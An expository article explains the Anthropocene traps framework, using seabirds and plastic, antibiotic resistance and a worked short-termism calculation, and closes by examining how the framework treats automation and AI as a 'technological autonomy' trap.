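# Technology and artificial intelligence in the Anthropocene traps framework

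## Evolutionary traps in animals and in human society

The Anthropocene traps framework describes how practices that once served people well can become harmful worldwide and hard to give up. A group led from the Stockholm Resilience Centre, a sustainability research institute at Stockholm University, developed it through seminars and workshops from 2020 to 2022. *Evolution of the polycrisis* (Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) describes 14 such traps, including ones related to climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons. The ninth, technological autonomy, covers automation, robotics and artificial intelligence (AI). It overlaps with what some AI safety researchers call gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation.

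The polycrisis of the title is a set of global crises that interact and make one another worse. It is happening in the Anthropocene, the present period, in which human activity is a main force shaping the Earth system. Geologists have not adopted the Anthropocene as a formal epoch, but scientists in many fields use the term. In *Evolution and sustainability*, the introduction to the journal issue that carried the traps paper, Søgaard Jørgensen, Weinberger and Waring (2024) trace the period back to cultural evolution. They define evolution broadly, as the appearance of new variants and their unequal transmission, so that tools, institutions and habits evolve as well as genes. People pass on what they have learned and later generations add to it, and this accumulated knowledge has let humans remake much of the planet. The global risks that came with this change make them doubt that it is the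 ultimate evolutionary success it could be seen as. The traps framework addresses this doubt using a concept from the study of animal behaviour.

### Seabirds and plastic

Animals seldom know directly whether a habitat is safe or a food is nourishing. They rely on cues, such as a smell or the glint of water, that were associated with good outcomes in their species' history. *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) describes how sudden human changes to the environment can break this association. Animals still follow the cue, but it no longer predicts a good outcome, so their evolved response lowers their survival or reproduction. This is called an evolutionary trap, and it can affect any decision an animal makes by cues, including what to eat and whom to mate with. An ecological trap is an evolutionary trap that affects the choice of habitat.

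Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues introduce their argument with the example of seabirds that swallow floating plastic. Some petrels and shearwaters find food on the open ocean partly by smell, including the smell of dimethyl sulfide, a gas common where small animals graze on drifting algae. A bird that flew towards it tended to reach a meal. In *Marine plastic debris emits a keystone infochemical for olfactory foraging seabirds*, Savoca, Wohlfeil and colleagues (2016) tested whether plastic gives off the same gas. They left small beads of three common plastics in the sea off California for a couple of weeks, long enough for grime to build up (Science News, *Ocean plastic emits chemical that tricks seabirds into eating trash*), and found that the beads then gave off dimethyl sulfide. They also found that species that respond to the gas had eaten plastic more often than those that don't. A University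 of California, Davis release, *Why do seabirds eat plastic?* (2016), put the difference at nearly six times.

Dell'Ariccia, Phillips and colleagues (2017), in *Comment on "Marine plastic debris emits a keystone infochemical"*, agreed that plastic may pick up the smell but doubted that the smell explains why birds eat it. They wrote that the comparison had classed three species as responsive although earlier tests had found them unresponsive, and had classified nine others that nobody had tested. They suggested that the birds are guided by sight instead. Among four species of prion, a group of small petrels, 69% of birds in the species without filtering plates in its bill had plastic in their stomachs, compared with 30% in the most specialised filter feeder. Petrels also pick out fragments of particular colours, whether or not they respond to the smell. And currents gather plankton and plastic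 in the same places, so a bird hunting there would meet plastic in any case. The two accounts differ over which cue misleads the birds, but in both, a response that used to bring food now brings plastic too.

Santos, Machovsky-Capuska and Andrades (2021), in *Plastic ingestion as an evolutionary trap*, explain why an animal would not simply become more careful about what it eats. A foraging animal can err by accepting something worthless or by rejecting something good. Its threshold for accepting an item evolved according to how much harm each error did. Where food is scarce or the diet broad, a low threshold works better, since an occasional bad mouthful does less harm than a missed meal. Plastic adds many bad mouthfuls that look, smell or feel like good ones, and animals with the old threshold eat them. Learning does not help much, because the damage often builds up slowly, long after swallowing,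 so the animal gets no usable feedback. Santos and colleagues conclude that people will have to break the trap, chiefly by making less plastic.

Swallowing plastic harms individual seabirds, although the best figures cover only part of the harm. Murphy, Baechler and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative risk assessment framework for mortality due to macroplastic ingestion*, gathered post-mortem records of 1,537 seabirds, of which 35.4% had swallowed plastic pieces of five millimetres or more. In their model, a bird with 11 pieces in its gut has a 50% chance of dying from them, and a bird with 23 pieces has a 90% chance. For rubber, mostly balloons, three pieces are enough for a 50% chance. Plastic was the reported cause of death for 1.6% of all the birds. Murphy and colleagues note that birds given post-mortems are not a random sample, and their model leaves out slow effects such as a stomach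 too full of plastic to hold food. How much eating plastic reduces seabird populations remains largely unknown.

To identify an evolutionary trap, Robertson and Blumstein (2019), in *How to disarm an evolutionary trap*, ask for evidence both that animals prefer the damaging option, or at least fail to prefer the better one, and that those that take it survive or reproduce less. The trap is severe if animals prefer the worse option, and an equal-preference trap if they prefer neither. Male giant jewel beetles were in a severe trap when they ignored fertile females nearby and mobbed discarded brown beer bottles, whose bumpy bases resembled a cluster of females. This continued until the manufacturer changed the bottle.

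It is less clear whether eating plastic is an evolutionary trap. An animal that prefers real food and swallows some plastic by accident would not, strictly, be in one. Santos and colleagues report that animals in laboratory studies have often liked plastic as much as food or somewhat less, that a few have preferred it, and that researchers know little about its appeal in the wild. *The evolution of personality disorders* therefore goes beyond the evidence when it repeats, in a passage on human psychology, the claim that seabirds choose plastic over fish.

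### From animals to global society

Researchers who study humans mostly use the term evolutionary mismatch, meaning a poor fit between a trait and the present environment. The usual example is the craving for fat and sugar, which once led people to seek game and fruit and now leads them to seek fast food and pastries. Mismatch is a broader idea than a trap, which also involves a behaviour that the organism itself keeps choosing. In a case from *Will human influences on evolutionary dynamics in the wild pervade the Anthropocene?*, a population that meets a lethal chemical is badly matched to its surroundings, although no animal in it has chosen anything.

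Researchers who study human behaviour rarely use the word "trap". Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues think this may have led those researchers to pay too little attention to the cues that keep people in harmful habits. They also think the difference in vocabulary may have kept evolutionary biologists apart from sustainability researchers, who often use the word in other senses.

The Anthropocene traps framework extends the concept of an evolutionary trap to humans in two steps. The first concerns individuals, for whom the measure of a trap is its effect on well-being as well as on biological fitness, which is success in surviving and reproducing. Well-being has an objective side, such as access to sanitation and health care, and a subjective side, which researchers measure by asking people how content they are or how able they are to fulfil their goals. The example given is overeating sugar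 where it is plentiful.

The second step extends the concept from the individual to industrial society as a whole. An Anthropocene trap is a global phenomenon, with dynamics on at least several continents, that makes one or more human practices maladaptive. At this level, maladaptation means harm to well-being, from incremental to catastrophic. Evidence for it can include large-scale trends in well-being and the condition of things well-being depends on, such as working institutions, the supply of goods, and a stable climate.

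To count as a potential Anthropocene trap, a phenomenon has to meet three criteria:

1. One can describe it as evolving from a process that was adaptive at first.
2. At the global level it shows signs of undesirable effects on human well-being, or researchers have hypothesised that it will show them in future.
3. It has a trapping mechanism, something that makes the negative effects harder to escape once it is active.

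Fossil fuel infrastructure is a clear example of an evolutionary trap. Power plants, pipelines and refineries gave people cheap energy, but they now contribute heavily to air pollution and climate change, and the money already invested in them delays their replacement. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues distinguish five trapping mechanisms, which they place in the last of four phases of a trap's development.

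Older research on social-ecological systems (societies together with the ecosystems they live from) described other kinds of traps. In a poverty trap, low income leaves people too little to invest, so their income stays low. In a rigidity trap, an institution or a managed ecosystem has become too tightly organised to adapt. Modellers usually represent such a trap as an undesirable stable equilibrium, to which the system returns after a small disturbance.

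The Stockholm group describes most Anthropocene traps as paths rather than stable states. For example, bacteria evolve resistance to an antibiotic, people develop a new drug, and the bacteria then evolve resistance to that one. This arms race has no equilibrium, but its feedbacks make the path hard to leave. In mathematical terms, the attractor is a trajectory instead of a point. Rapid change and constant innovation would therefore be evidence against a poverty trap, but they are compatible with an Anthropocene trap. The group does allow that some of its traps, those without any adaptation, may still be stable states.

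### The 14 traps

The traps fall into three groups by origin. Global traps result from humans cooperating at ever larger scales. Technology traps result from the habit of solving problems with new technology, which then creates new problems. Structural traps arise when an action and its consequences are far apart in space or time.

| Group | Trap | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 1. Simplification | Specialised systems, such as farming built on few crops, break easily under shocks |
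| | 2. Growth-for-growth | Institutions pursue economic growth at the cost of well-being |
| | 3. Overshoot | Material growth pushes the Earth system past tipping points |
| | 4. Division | Global cooperation is unstable, and the risk of international conflict grows |
| | 5. Contagion | Worldwide connections let diseases and other shocks spread |
| Technology | 6. Infrastructure lock-in | Sunk costs keep harmful structures in use |
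| | 7. Chemical pollution | Complex or long-lasting compounds harm people and ecosystems |
| | 8. Existential technology | Arms races produce weapons of mass destruction |
| | 9. Technological autonomy | People rely on automated systems that may stop serving human needs |
| | 10. Dis- and misinformation | Digital media help falsehoods to spread |
| Structural | 11. Short-termism | Quick benefits win out over lasting ones |
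| | 12. Overconsumption | Buyers live far from the damage that production does |
| | 13. Biosphere disconnect | People cut off from ecosystems lose awareness of what these provide |
| | 14. Local social capital loss | Online contact displaces ties between neighbours |

### Foresight, and a measure that depends on values

Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues ask whether industrial societies might be "naive" to their own trajectory in the way that seabirds are naive to plastic. For several of the 14 traps, these societies plainly are not naive, because they know a good deal about what carbon dioxide and nuclear weapons do, whereas a bird cannot know what plastic will do to it. One could object that people who foresee a harm and carry on regardless are not in a trap, because they are either choosing badly or have conflicting interests. Economists have long described such conflicts without drawing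 on evolutionary biology.

In *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps*, Greggor, Trimmer and colleagues (2019) argue that an animal's ability to learn is a poor predictor of whether it escapes a trap. A frog that lays her eggs and leaves never finds out that the pond dried up too soon. Gannets that follow fishing boats get easy meals of discarded fish, which are unsuitable for their chicks, and to stop they would have to learn to avoid what seems to be a reward. Greggor and colleagues also count humans as trapped, citing our attraction to sugar and fat. They study learning from experience rather than foresight, but the sugar example is relevant to foresight too, since plenty of people who overeat have heard the warnings.

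Among states, the gap between knowing and acting has another source, the conflict between a country's own interest and everyone's. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues observe that many countries currently benefit from not cooperating on global sustainability. A government in that position may understand its situation perfectly well, with no false cue misleading it, and still not cooperate. The third criterion explains such cases, and the word "trap" mainly adds the history of how a once beneficial practice led to a position that no country can leave on its own. The original sense of the word fits better where harm is out of sight, as when a shopper never sees the damage at the far end of a supply chain.

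Oddly, the three criteria mention neither cues nor preference, although both are central to the animal concept and the neglect of cues was one of the group's reasons for wanting the word "trap". The distinction between severe and equal-preference traps also moves away from preference. Robertson and Blumstein define it by what animals prefer, whereas Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues describe it by how visibly a population suffers, then set it aside and ask instead which areas of human well-being a trap affects.

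The introduction to the journal issue summarises work by Peter Richerson and colleagues, who distinguish blind forces in cultural evolution, such as drift, from forces of human agency, such as learning and creativity. They argue that agency drove the Anthropocene, because people found clever ways to exploit resources for short-term gain. They want people to steer cultural evolution more deliberately, this time towards long-term results.

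Replacing fitness with well-being raises a separate difficulty, because well-being is partly a matter of judgement. Biologists can measure fitness without relying on anybody's values, by counting survivors and their young. By that measure modern humans have done extremely well, with a population that has grown explosively, and many of the 14 traps would not qualify until a catastrophe occurred. Contraception would look like a trap because it lowers the number of children people have, and few would accept that verdict. So there are good reasons to want another measure for humans. But objective and subjective indicators of well-being can conflict, and a practice can help the living while it harms their grandchildren, or help one continent at the expense of another. People could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a practice has become maladaptive.

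Scholars have not settled what fitness means for a species that changes its culture on purpose, and Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues "choose to be pragmatic" rather than try to settle it. Focusing on well-being lets them study many evolutionary processes that jointly affect human life. It also allows for the fact that people, unlike petrels, can set goals and work towards them. The researchers acknowledge that such goals are sometimes normative.

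This is a fair reason to start research, but it makes the criteria easy to meet. Almost any widespread practice was useful to somebody at the start, and the second criterion accepts harm that researchers have so far only hypothesised. A seabird biologist with no evidence that birds prefer plastic or die from eating it would have no trap to report, whereas a technology can enter the list of 14 because of harm it might do later. The case for calling such a technology a trap depends mostly on evidence for the mechanism that is supposed to make it hard to leave.

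## How a trap forms and closes

Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues propose that Anthropocene traps develop in four phases. In the first, initiation, an innovation such as a technology, an institution or a practice sets society on a new course. In the second, scaling, the innovation spreads around the world and people come to depend on it. In the third, masking, harm has begun, but distance, complexity or slow change hides the early signs. In the fourth, trapping, some mechanism makes it very hard to change course, and serious harm to well-being becomes more likely. They derived the phases from their own set of 14 traps and describe the model as a simple start. Earlier researchers had described similar cycles in fisheries, forests and other managed ecosystems. The new model applies the idea to the whole world and adds cultural evolution.

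### Antibiotic resistance in four phases

The group's example is antibiotic resistance, which contributes to at least two of the 14 traps, contagion and chemical pollution, but is not itself one of them. An antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria. Bacteria that survive multiply and pass on whatever protected them, and some also transfer resistance genes to other species. Heavy use of a drug therefore tends to make it less effective.

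Initiation was the discovery and first use of antibiotics. Globaia's *The Anthropocene Traps*, an online guide to the framework, dates it to the discovery of penicillin in 1928. During scaling, roughly from the 1950s to the 1990s, hospitals and livestock farms came to rely on the drugs. When bacteria became resistant to one class of antibiotics, people turned to another, which solved the immediate problem but left its cause in place. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues call this switching sequential exploitation and compare it to fishing fleets that exhaust one stock and move on to the next.

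In the masking phase, people took antibiotics for granted while resistance spread between countries, and poor monitoring delayed the response. Monitoring is still poor. In a survey of 183 countries, only 36% reported having a national reference laboratory equipped to test for a selected set of bacteria and fungi, and just over half reported systems to monitor antibiotic use and track resistance (WHO, *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing*, 2026).

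The trapping phase has two elements in this example. Bacteria that resist every available drug could be a tipping point. Health systems also now depend so heavily on antibiotics that they can't simply stop using them, because surgery, childbirth and cancer care are all riskier without effective antibiotics.

Governments now know about the problem, but few have it under control. The same survey found that 173 countries had plans to address resistance, up from 79 in 2017, but only 22% had both funded and fully implemented them. Global Issues' *Patients running out of options as antibiotics stop working against common infections* (2026) gives figures from the World Health Organization and the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control. Resistant infections with *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium, rose by an estimated 72% between 2019 and 2025, although the target was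 a 5% fall. The phases can evidently overlap, because some countries can measure the problem but not stop it, while others can barely detect it.

The trend in deaths is more mixed. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* modelled deaths for 204 countries and territories, including places with no data of their own. As *Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatric Infections* reports, the study attributed 1.14 million deaths directly to resistance in 2021 and forecast that this could rise to 1.91 million a year by 2050 if present trends continue. But among children under five, deaths from resistance fell by more than half between 1990 and 2021, largely because of vaccination, infection prevention and better access to care. So even in the trapping phase, people can greatly reduce the harm without leaving the path they are on.

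### Competition between groups

The group attributes much of the growth in the early phases to multi-level selection, in which selection acts on groups as well as individuals. Within a group, a selfish person may do better than a generous one, but cooperative groups can outcompete uncooperative ones. Their customs and institutions then spread as they grow or as others copy them. Over thousands of years this has favoured larger and more cooperative societies.

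Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues describe the process as a loop. Larger societies let people specialise, which makes production more efficient and leads to growth. Growth increases the need for resources, which societies meet by fighting or by cooperating over a wider area. Wider cooperation makes society larger still. Each step carries the risk of one of the five global traps. Specialisation can lead to simplification, for instance, and wider connections can lead to contagion. A second loop, in which people use more technology to solve the problems technology causes, reinforces the first.

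In *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene*, Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024) give a longer history of the same process, which they describe as a ratchet. A group that learns to get more out of its environment, for example by cooperative hunting or irrigation, grows and spreads, and the larger group then develops still more powerful methods. They estimate that human groups have grown by eight orders of magnitude over human evolution. For most of that time no group could affect all the others, but since the industrial revolution a single large society has been able to change the environment for everyone.

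### Humanity has no rival

Waring and colleagues argue that the processes that built human cooperation may now obstruct solutions to global environmental problems. Keeping a lake clean requires agreement among the people who live around it, but protecting the climate requires agreement among countries all over the world. In their account, societies tend to develop rules for a given scale only after they have reached that scale, which is why fines for pollution are stronger within nations than between them.

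Selection among groups can improve such rules only if there are many groups. Fierce competition between gangs of lobster fishers, for example, seems to have strengthened cooperation within each gang. For the same process to produce good rules for a planet, there would have to be many planetary societies, so that those with better rules could outlast the others or be copied by them. Humanity has only one planet and no rival at that scale, which Waring and colleagues call the population structure problem. A common enemy might unite people for a while, but it would not give them a second global society whose institutions they could copy.

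Meanwhile, nations and companies keep competing, and Waring and colleagues think this competition rewards those that extract more resources. Across countries, carbon emissions per person rise with the Human Development Index, a measure based on income, education and life expectancy. Across large corporations, total emissions rise with revenue. Waring and colleagues take both patterns as signs of selection for higher emissions. This evidence is weak, because a correlation between wealth and emissions does not show that groups with low emissions shrink or that fewer groups copy them.

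They also expect companies to evolve much faster than governments. There are about 200 nations, which last around 250 years each, and an estimated 300 million companies, which last less than 20 years on average. A company can often leave behind the damage it causes, whereas a nation has a territory to look after.

Waring and colleagues see two possible paths from here. Societies could cooperate more and build global rules, or they could compete more directly for resources, which would favour ever more aggressive groups and could end in war. Waring and colleagues think the second path has more evolutionary momentum, but say there is not yet enough evidence to judge how realistic it is. They call their theory new and untested, and most of the evidence for selection among human groups comes from case studies.

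Waring and colleagues also name several points against this argument. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, without competition from another planet. Existing models of how groups come to manage resources also leave out foresight and complex reasoning, so people may do better than the models predict. And protecting the climate takes far less cooperation than merging humanity into a single society would. The argument therefore supports the fairly limited conclusion that competition among groups is unlikely to produce global rules by itself. People have to make such rules deliberately, often against the short-term interests of their own group. Waring and colleagues suggest treaties and market regulation that change what competition rewards, such as carbon taxes and tariffs.

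### How harm stays hidden

Growth on this scale also makes harm harder to notice. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues describe two ways this happens: shifting baselines and masked interactions.

Baselines shift when the environment changes quickly and people lose knowledge of its earlier state, so that each generation takes a more damaged version as normal. The large volume of information from modern communications makes this loss worse. With antibiotics, people's expectations shift. Someone who has always had drugs that work may not realise how dangerous an infected cut once was, and so may see little reason to use the drugs sparingly.

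Interactions are masked when an action and its effects are far apart. People who overgrazed their own pasture soon went hungry, which helped keep overgrazing in check. Global trade and urban life have weakened that check, because city residents see little of the distant forests, fields and oceans that supply them. Careful local monitoring doesn't solve the problem, since local conditions no longer reflect a community's total impact. Likewise, a doctor who prescribes an antibiotic sees the patient recover, but the resistance it encourages may appear later in someone else.

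Both processes make the information that people pass on less useful, one because the information is out of date and the other because it covers too small an area. The group therefore treats them as part of cultural evolution, but acknowledges that they are well established in sustainability science and less so as evolutionary processes.

### The five trapping mechanisms

Hidden harm delays a response but does not by itself make a practice hard to leave. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues identify five mechanisms that do, and a trap can involve more than one.

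Constraints arise when a society has lost the variety it needs to adapt. Even if people see the warning signs, they have no good alternative ready. The Beijer Institute (2024), where several members of the group work, gives the example of farming that relies on a few highly productive crops. If disease or drought hits one of them, farmers have little else to fall back on. Institutions that developed around the same intensive methods can add to the constraint.

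Conflict keeps a harmful practice going when each party is fairly well off under it and would lose by changing first. In climate negotiations, low- and middle-income countries see little short-term benefit in cutting emissions quickly if that holds back their development, and high-income countries are not meeting their own targets. An agreement could leave everyone better off, but the parties cannot settle who should bear the cost. Powerful companies and governments that profit from the current arrangement can also block change.

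A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system moves into a new state. It is a trap because people may cross it before they feel the consequences, and because reversing the shift may take a much larger change than the one that caused it, a property known as hysteresis. For instance, an ice sheet that has collapsed in a warmer climate would not grow back as soon as temperatures returned to the level at which the collapse began.

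Permanence is the main mechanism in the technology traps. People store and share knowledge so well that a material technology, once invented, is unlikely to disappear entirely. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case among these traps, because uninventing them is possible in theory but has proved very hard. However, a technology's use can decline while the knowledge survives, as the fall in the number of warheads shows. Permanence explains why a technology can always come back, but not why people keep depending on it. This matters for AI because permanence is the only mechanism assigned to it.

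Scale mismatch occurs when decisions and their consequences differ in scale and people cannot easily realign them, as when shoppers buy goods from distant supply chains. The group calls this mechanism softer than the permanence of technology but thinks it could matter just as much. It is also hard to separate from masking, because the same distance that hides the harm is supposed to make the practice hard to leave. This blurs the line between the third and fourth phases for the structural traps, which all depend on scale mismatch.

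### Why a trap can keep moving

A society caught by these mechanisms can keep changing, since the group models many traps as attracting trajectories rather than as stable states. If something pushes the system off such a trajectory, feedbacks bring it back, but to a later point along it.

A new antibiotic is a push of this kind. It cures infections that older drugs no longer cure, so for a time resistance matters less. Once it is widely used, the arms race resumes, and it soon becomes another drug that no longer works reliably.

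The choice of model also affects which remedies might work. In a simple poverty trap, one large grant can lift a household past the point where its income begins to sustain itself. On an attracting trajectory, a large push may only delay the trap unless it also weakens the feedback. For antibiotics, that would mean preventing infections and avoiding unnecessary use as well as developing new drugs.

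So far this is a proposal for modelling traps rather than a tested result. The group gives no equations and says the work may need entirely new techniques, partly because the models would have to combine fast and slow processes and sudden and gradual changes. The rise in resistant *Klebsiella* infections shows that the system is changing, but not that it would be drawn back to its current path if disturbed. Resistance could instead be climbing slowly towards a high, stable level. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to see whether the system returns to its earlier course after a disturbance, such as a lasting cut in antibiotic use.

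### Short-termism and quick fixes

People often respond to the problems a trap causes in ways that deepen it. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues observe that societies tend to deal with consequences that are immediate, local and measured, and to neglect those that are delayed, distant or unmeasured. For example, farmers adopted fertilisers, pesticides and machinery one after another to reduce labour costs. Each solved a visible problem, but together they made farming more dependent on bought inputs. The group treats this focus on short-term growth and quick technological fixes as a trap in itself, called short-termism, which also strengthens other traps.

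The following calculation, which is not from the group's paper, illustrates how a short planning horizon can lock a society into a practice. Suppose the practice yields a net benefit of 10 − t in year t, so it brings in 9 in year 1, breaks even in year 10, and loses more each year after that. Leaving after t years causes a one-time loss of 5t, which grows because people keep building things that depend on the practice. After leaving, the society gains and loses nothing further. At the end of each year, a planner adds up the net losses that leaving would avoid within the planning horizon, and the society leaves if the total is larger than 5t.

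For a planner who looks five years ahead, the avoided losses are 5t − 35. The exit cost is 5t, which is always 35 more than the avoided losses, so this planner never leaves, however large the yearly losses become. For a planner who looks ten years ahead, the avoided losses are 10t − 45. These equal the exit cost in year 9 and exceed it by 55 to 50 in year 10, when this planner leaves.

| End of year | Yield that year | Cost of leaving | Losses avoided over next 5 years | Losses avoided over next 10 years |
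|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 25 | −10 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 45 | 10 | 45 |
| 10 | 0 | 50 | 15 | 55 |
| 15 | −5 | 75 | 40 | 105 |
| 20 | −10 | 100 | 65 | 155 |

Suppose the harm stays masked until year 15. The ten-year planner sees no reason to leave in year 10 and discovers the harm five years later. Leaving then costs 75 instead of 50, and the practice has lost 15 in the meantime, so the delay adds 40 in total.

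Even without masking, looking ten years ahead is not enough. Counting from the start, a society that leaves in year 10 has a net loss of 5, from 45 in benefits and 50 in exit costs. Leaving in year 4 or 5 would have given it a net gain of 10. The practice was still beneficial then, but each further year added at least as much to exit costs as to benefits. The best time to leave is well before any harm is visible, when it would be hardest to persuade anyone to leave.

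These results depend heavily on the assumption that the exit cost keeps rising. It grows by 5 a year, as fast as the losses that the five-year planner can see. That planner would leave in year 36 if the cost grew by 4 a year, and in year 12 if it stayed at 20. With one more year of foresight, the planner would also leave, but not until year 40. The results also depend on the losses continuing to grow. If they levelled off at 5 a year, even the ten-year planner would never leave.

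The example assumes a single planner who bears all the losses. If they fell on another country or a later generation, a longer horizon would not help unless the planner cared about those people. The example also assumes that nothing replaces the abandoned practice. A replacement that yielded 8 a year would bring in 40 over five years, more than the missing 35, and the five-year planner would switch at once. Cheaper renewable energy has had some of this effect on fossil fuels, which is one reason the group rates the trend in infrastructure lock-in as mixed rather than growing.

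## What the framework says about autonomous technology and AI

Replacing a coal plant with solar panels is a technical remedy for a problem that technology caused. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues think people tend to choose such remedies, and that this habit sustains a cycle they call the innovation loop. They trace all five technology traps to this loop, including technological autonomy, which covers AI.

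### The innovation loop

The loop builds on niche construction, a concept from biology. Organisms alter their surroundings as well as adapting to them, and sometimes the alteration changes which traits help them survive and reproduce. A beaver's dam, for example, creates a pond, so later beavers live in a pond rather than a stream. Dorninger, Menéndez and Caniglia (2024) give a human example in *Social-ecological niche construction for sustainability*. After weaning, the body usually stops making the enzyme that digests milk sugar, but in societies that took up dairying, people evolved to keep making it as adults.

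In that case a cultural practice changed selection on genes. Cultural practices can also change selection on culture, which matters more for the innovation loop. In cultural niche construction, a practice or tool alters the environment, and the altered environment then favours some practices and tools over others. For instance, cars allowed people to build suburbs with long distances between homes, shops and workplaces, and anyone who moves to such a suburb has a strong reason to buy a car.

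The innovation loop combines two self-reinforcing processes. In the first, a new technology has unintended environmental or social consequences, and people often deal with them by inventing something else, which has unintended consequences of its own. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues connect this cycle to a preference people can have for new material technology over other ways of responding to environmental change. For example, a farmer whose pesticide has stopped working could rotate crops, but may well look for a stronger pesticide.

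The other process is a ratchet, in which people keep what earlier generations invented and build new technologies out of it. A smartphone, for example, combines an existing radio, battery, camera, touchscreen and computer. Each invention adds to the stock of parts, so more complex technologies become available to combine or improve. This can accelerate because doubling the stock roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs. Ten technologies can form 45 pairs, and twenty can form 190. Most pairs are useless, but if the useful share stays constant, opportunities for invention grow faster than the stock. Opportunities for two technologies to interact in ways that nobody planned also grow faster than the stock.

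The innovation loop also connects with the loop of growing societies and resource needs, which Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues hold responsible for the global traps. They identify three links. Resource shortages are one kind of unintended consequence that prompts people to invent. Larger and more cooperative societies are often better at inventing. New technology is one of the main ways societies specialise, become more efficient and meet their need for resources, which helps them grow further.

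The preference for technical remedies is the closest parallel in this part of the framework to an animal's preference in an evolutionary trap. If people are drawn to new devices much as jewel beetles are drawn to bottles, the comparison with animals is stronger than the three criteria for an Anthropocene trap would make it. Globaia describes the preference more firmly than the 2023 paper does, writing that humans have an "unusual preference" for new technology over changes in behaviour. But the group reports no measurements of this preference, and people may simply choose technical remedies because they often work, as antibiotics and vaccines did. To show that the preference is a trap in the biologists' sense, researchers would have to find cases in which people had a better alternative and still chose the device.

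### Risk spirals

Dorninger and colleagues describe a more troubling version of the cycle, a "risk spiral" in which a remedy for one danger creates the next. They take the term from the historian Rolf Peter Sieferle. People burned fossil fuels on a large scale partly to make their energy supply less uncertain. This changed the climate, and some now propose to counter the change with geoengineering, the deliberate manipulation of the climate. Nobody can foresee how that would affect the planet's natural cycles. Armin Grunwald, who studies the effects of technology, refers to a similar "vicious circle" in the subtitle of his discussion of the same theme in *Toward a ‘Good’ Anthropocene* (Grunwald 2026).

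Technologies can also leave what Dorninger and colleagues call wicked legacies. Nuclear power plants, large dams and space debris need constant attention to keep them working or stop them from becoming dangerous. A society that builds such things commits its descendants to looking after them. Dorninger and colleagues expect that in future, dealing with the effects of what people have built may shape a society's path more than dealing with nature.

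Dorninger and colleagues argue that industrial societies have postponed natural limits rather than escaped them. A region can import food, raise its harvests with fertiliser made from fossil fuels, or send its waste abroad. All three relieve local pressure but use up resources or cause pollution in other places and for later generations. Dorninger and colleagues compare this with living on credit. They also warn of a cliff edge, where a society's fortunes improve steadily for a long time and then drop suddenly. Their warning is about energy, materials and ecosystems, and they do not discuss AI.

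Whether a cycle of remedies becomes a spiral depends on how large each new problem is compared with the one before it. If each remedy removes a problem completely but creates another half as large, a problem of size 100 leads to problems of 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, and the total, including the original, never exceeds 200. If each new problem is instead 1.2 times as large as the last, a problem of 100 grows to about 619 after ten remedies. The innovation loop has the same structure in both cases, but the danger keeps growing only in the second. Even then, a society might be better off if the benefits of its inventions grew faster than the harm.

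The 2023 paper's evidence does not settle which case is typical. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues report that many forms of chemical pollution have decreased while new forms are increasing. Renewable energy has become cheaper, but investment in fossil fuels continues. The number of nuclear warheads has fallen, but slightly more countries have them, and some states have abandoned disarmament treaties. The group therefore rates the trend as mixed for three of the five technology traps. It rates the other two, technological autonomy and dis- and misinformation, as growing, and both depend on digital technology.

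Refrigerants are an example of a cycle that became smaller but did not end. Manufacturers replaced toxic gases with chlorofluorocarbons, which turned out to destroy ozone, and later replaced those with compounds that spare the ozone layer but still warm the climate. People have since begun to phase down these compounds. Each change brought a new problem, but few people would want to return to the toxic gases.

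The loop also appears in everyday uses of AI. When students began to hand in chatbot-written essays, some schools bought software to detect them. The detectors sometimes flag essays that students wrote themselves, and other programs now rewrite chatbot text so that detectors miss it. Schools could instead have asked for more writing in class, which needs no new technology.

### Why autonomy comes late in the loop

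Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues assign each global trap to one step of its loop, but they treat the technology traps as results of the whole innovation loop. They describe infrastructure lock-in and chemical pollution as the more fundamental results, and existential technology, technological autonomy, and dis- and misinformation as "later-stage phenomena of advanced technology".

The paper explains this division only briefly, but the ratchet may explain it. A machine that acts on its own in complicated surroundings requires computing, sensors, electricity and large amounts of data, each of which depends on a long series of earlier inventions. Nuclear weapons and worldwide digital media also required a great deal of earlier technology. A society can become dependent on a road network or poison a river without any computers.

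"Later-stage" describes when a trap appears in the history of technology, not how far it has developed. Nuclear weapons are a later-stage technology, and the group places existential technology in the fourth and last phase, trapping, but places technological autonomy no further than the third.

The group presents AI as a product of the loop and does not consider that AI might also drive it. Globaia includes research among the activities that autonomous systems are increasingly taking over. If machines do part of the inventing, they can speed up the discovery of remedies and the combination of existing technologies, and bring unintended consequences sooner. The group assumes that people do the inventing, so a full account of AI within this theory would need a link from AI back to innovation.

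### The technological autonomy trap

The 2023 paper gives technological autonomy one row in its main table and a few sentences in the text. The row states that "reliance on automation can backfire if systems become misaligned to human needs". In this account, automation is useful at first, people come to rely on it, and harm follows if the systems stop serving them. The harm does not require a machine with superhuman intelligence. An ordinary program that sorts job applications could contribute to it.

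To judge the trend, the group looked at AI and robotics and found that investment in both was rising and that new forms were appearing, such as self-driving cars and generative AI, which produces text and images. It cites two works. One is the *AI Index* for 2022, a yearly report from Stanford University that came out before the release of ChatGPT. The other is about robots in the construction industry and, judging by its title, deals with the obstacles to adopting them. AI is clearly on the rise, but these indicators measure spending and invention. They don't measure how far people rely on the systems or whether the systems serve them badly, which are the two concerns in the description of the trap.

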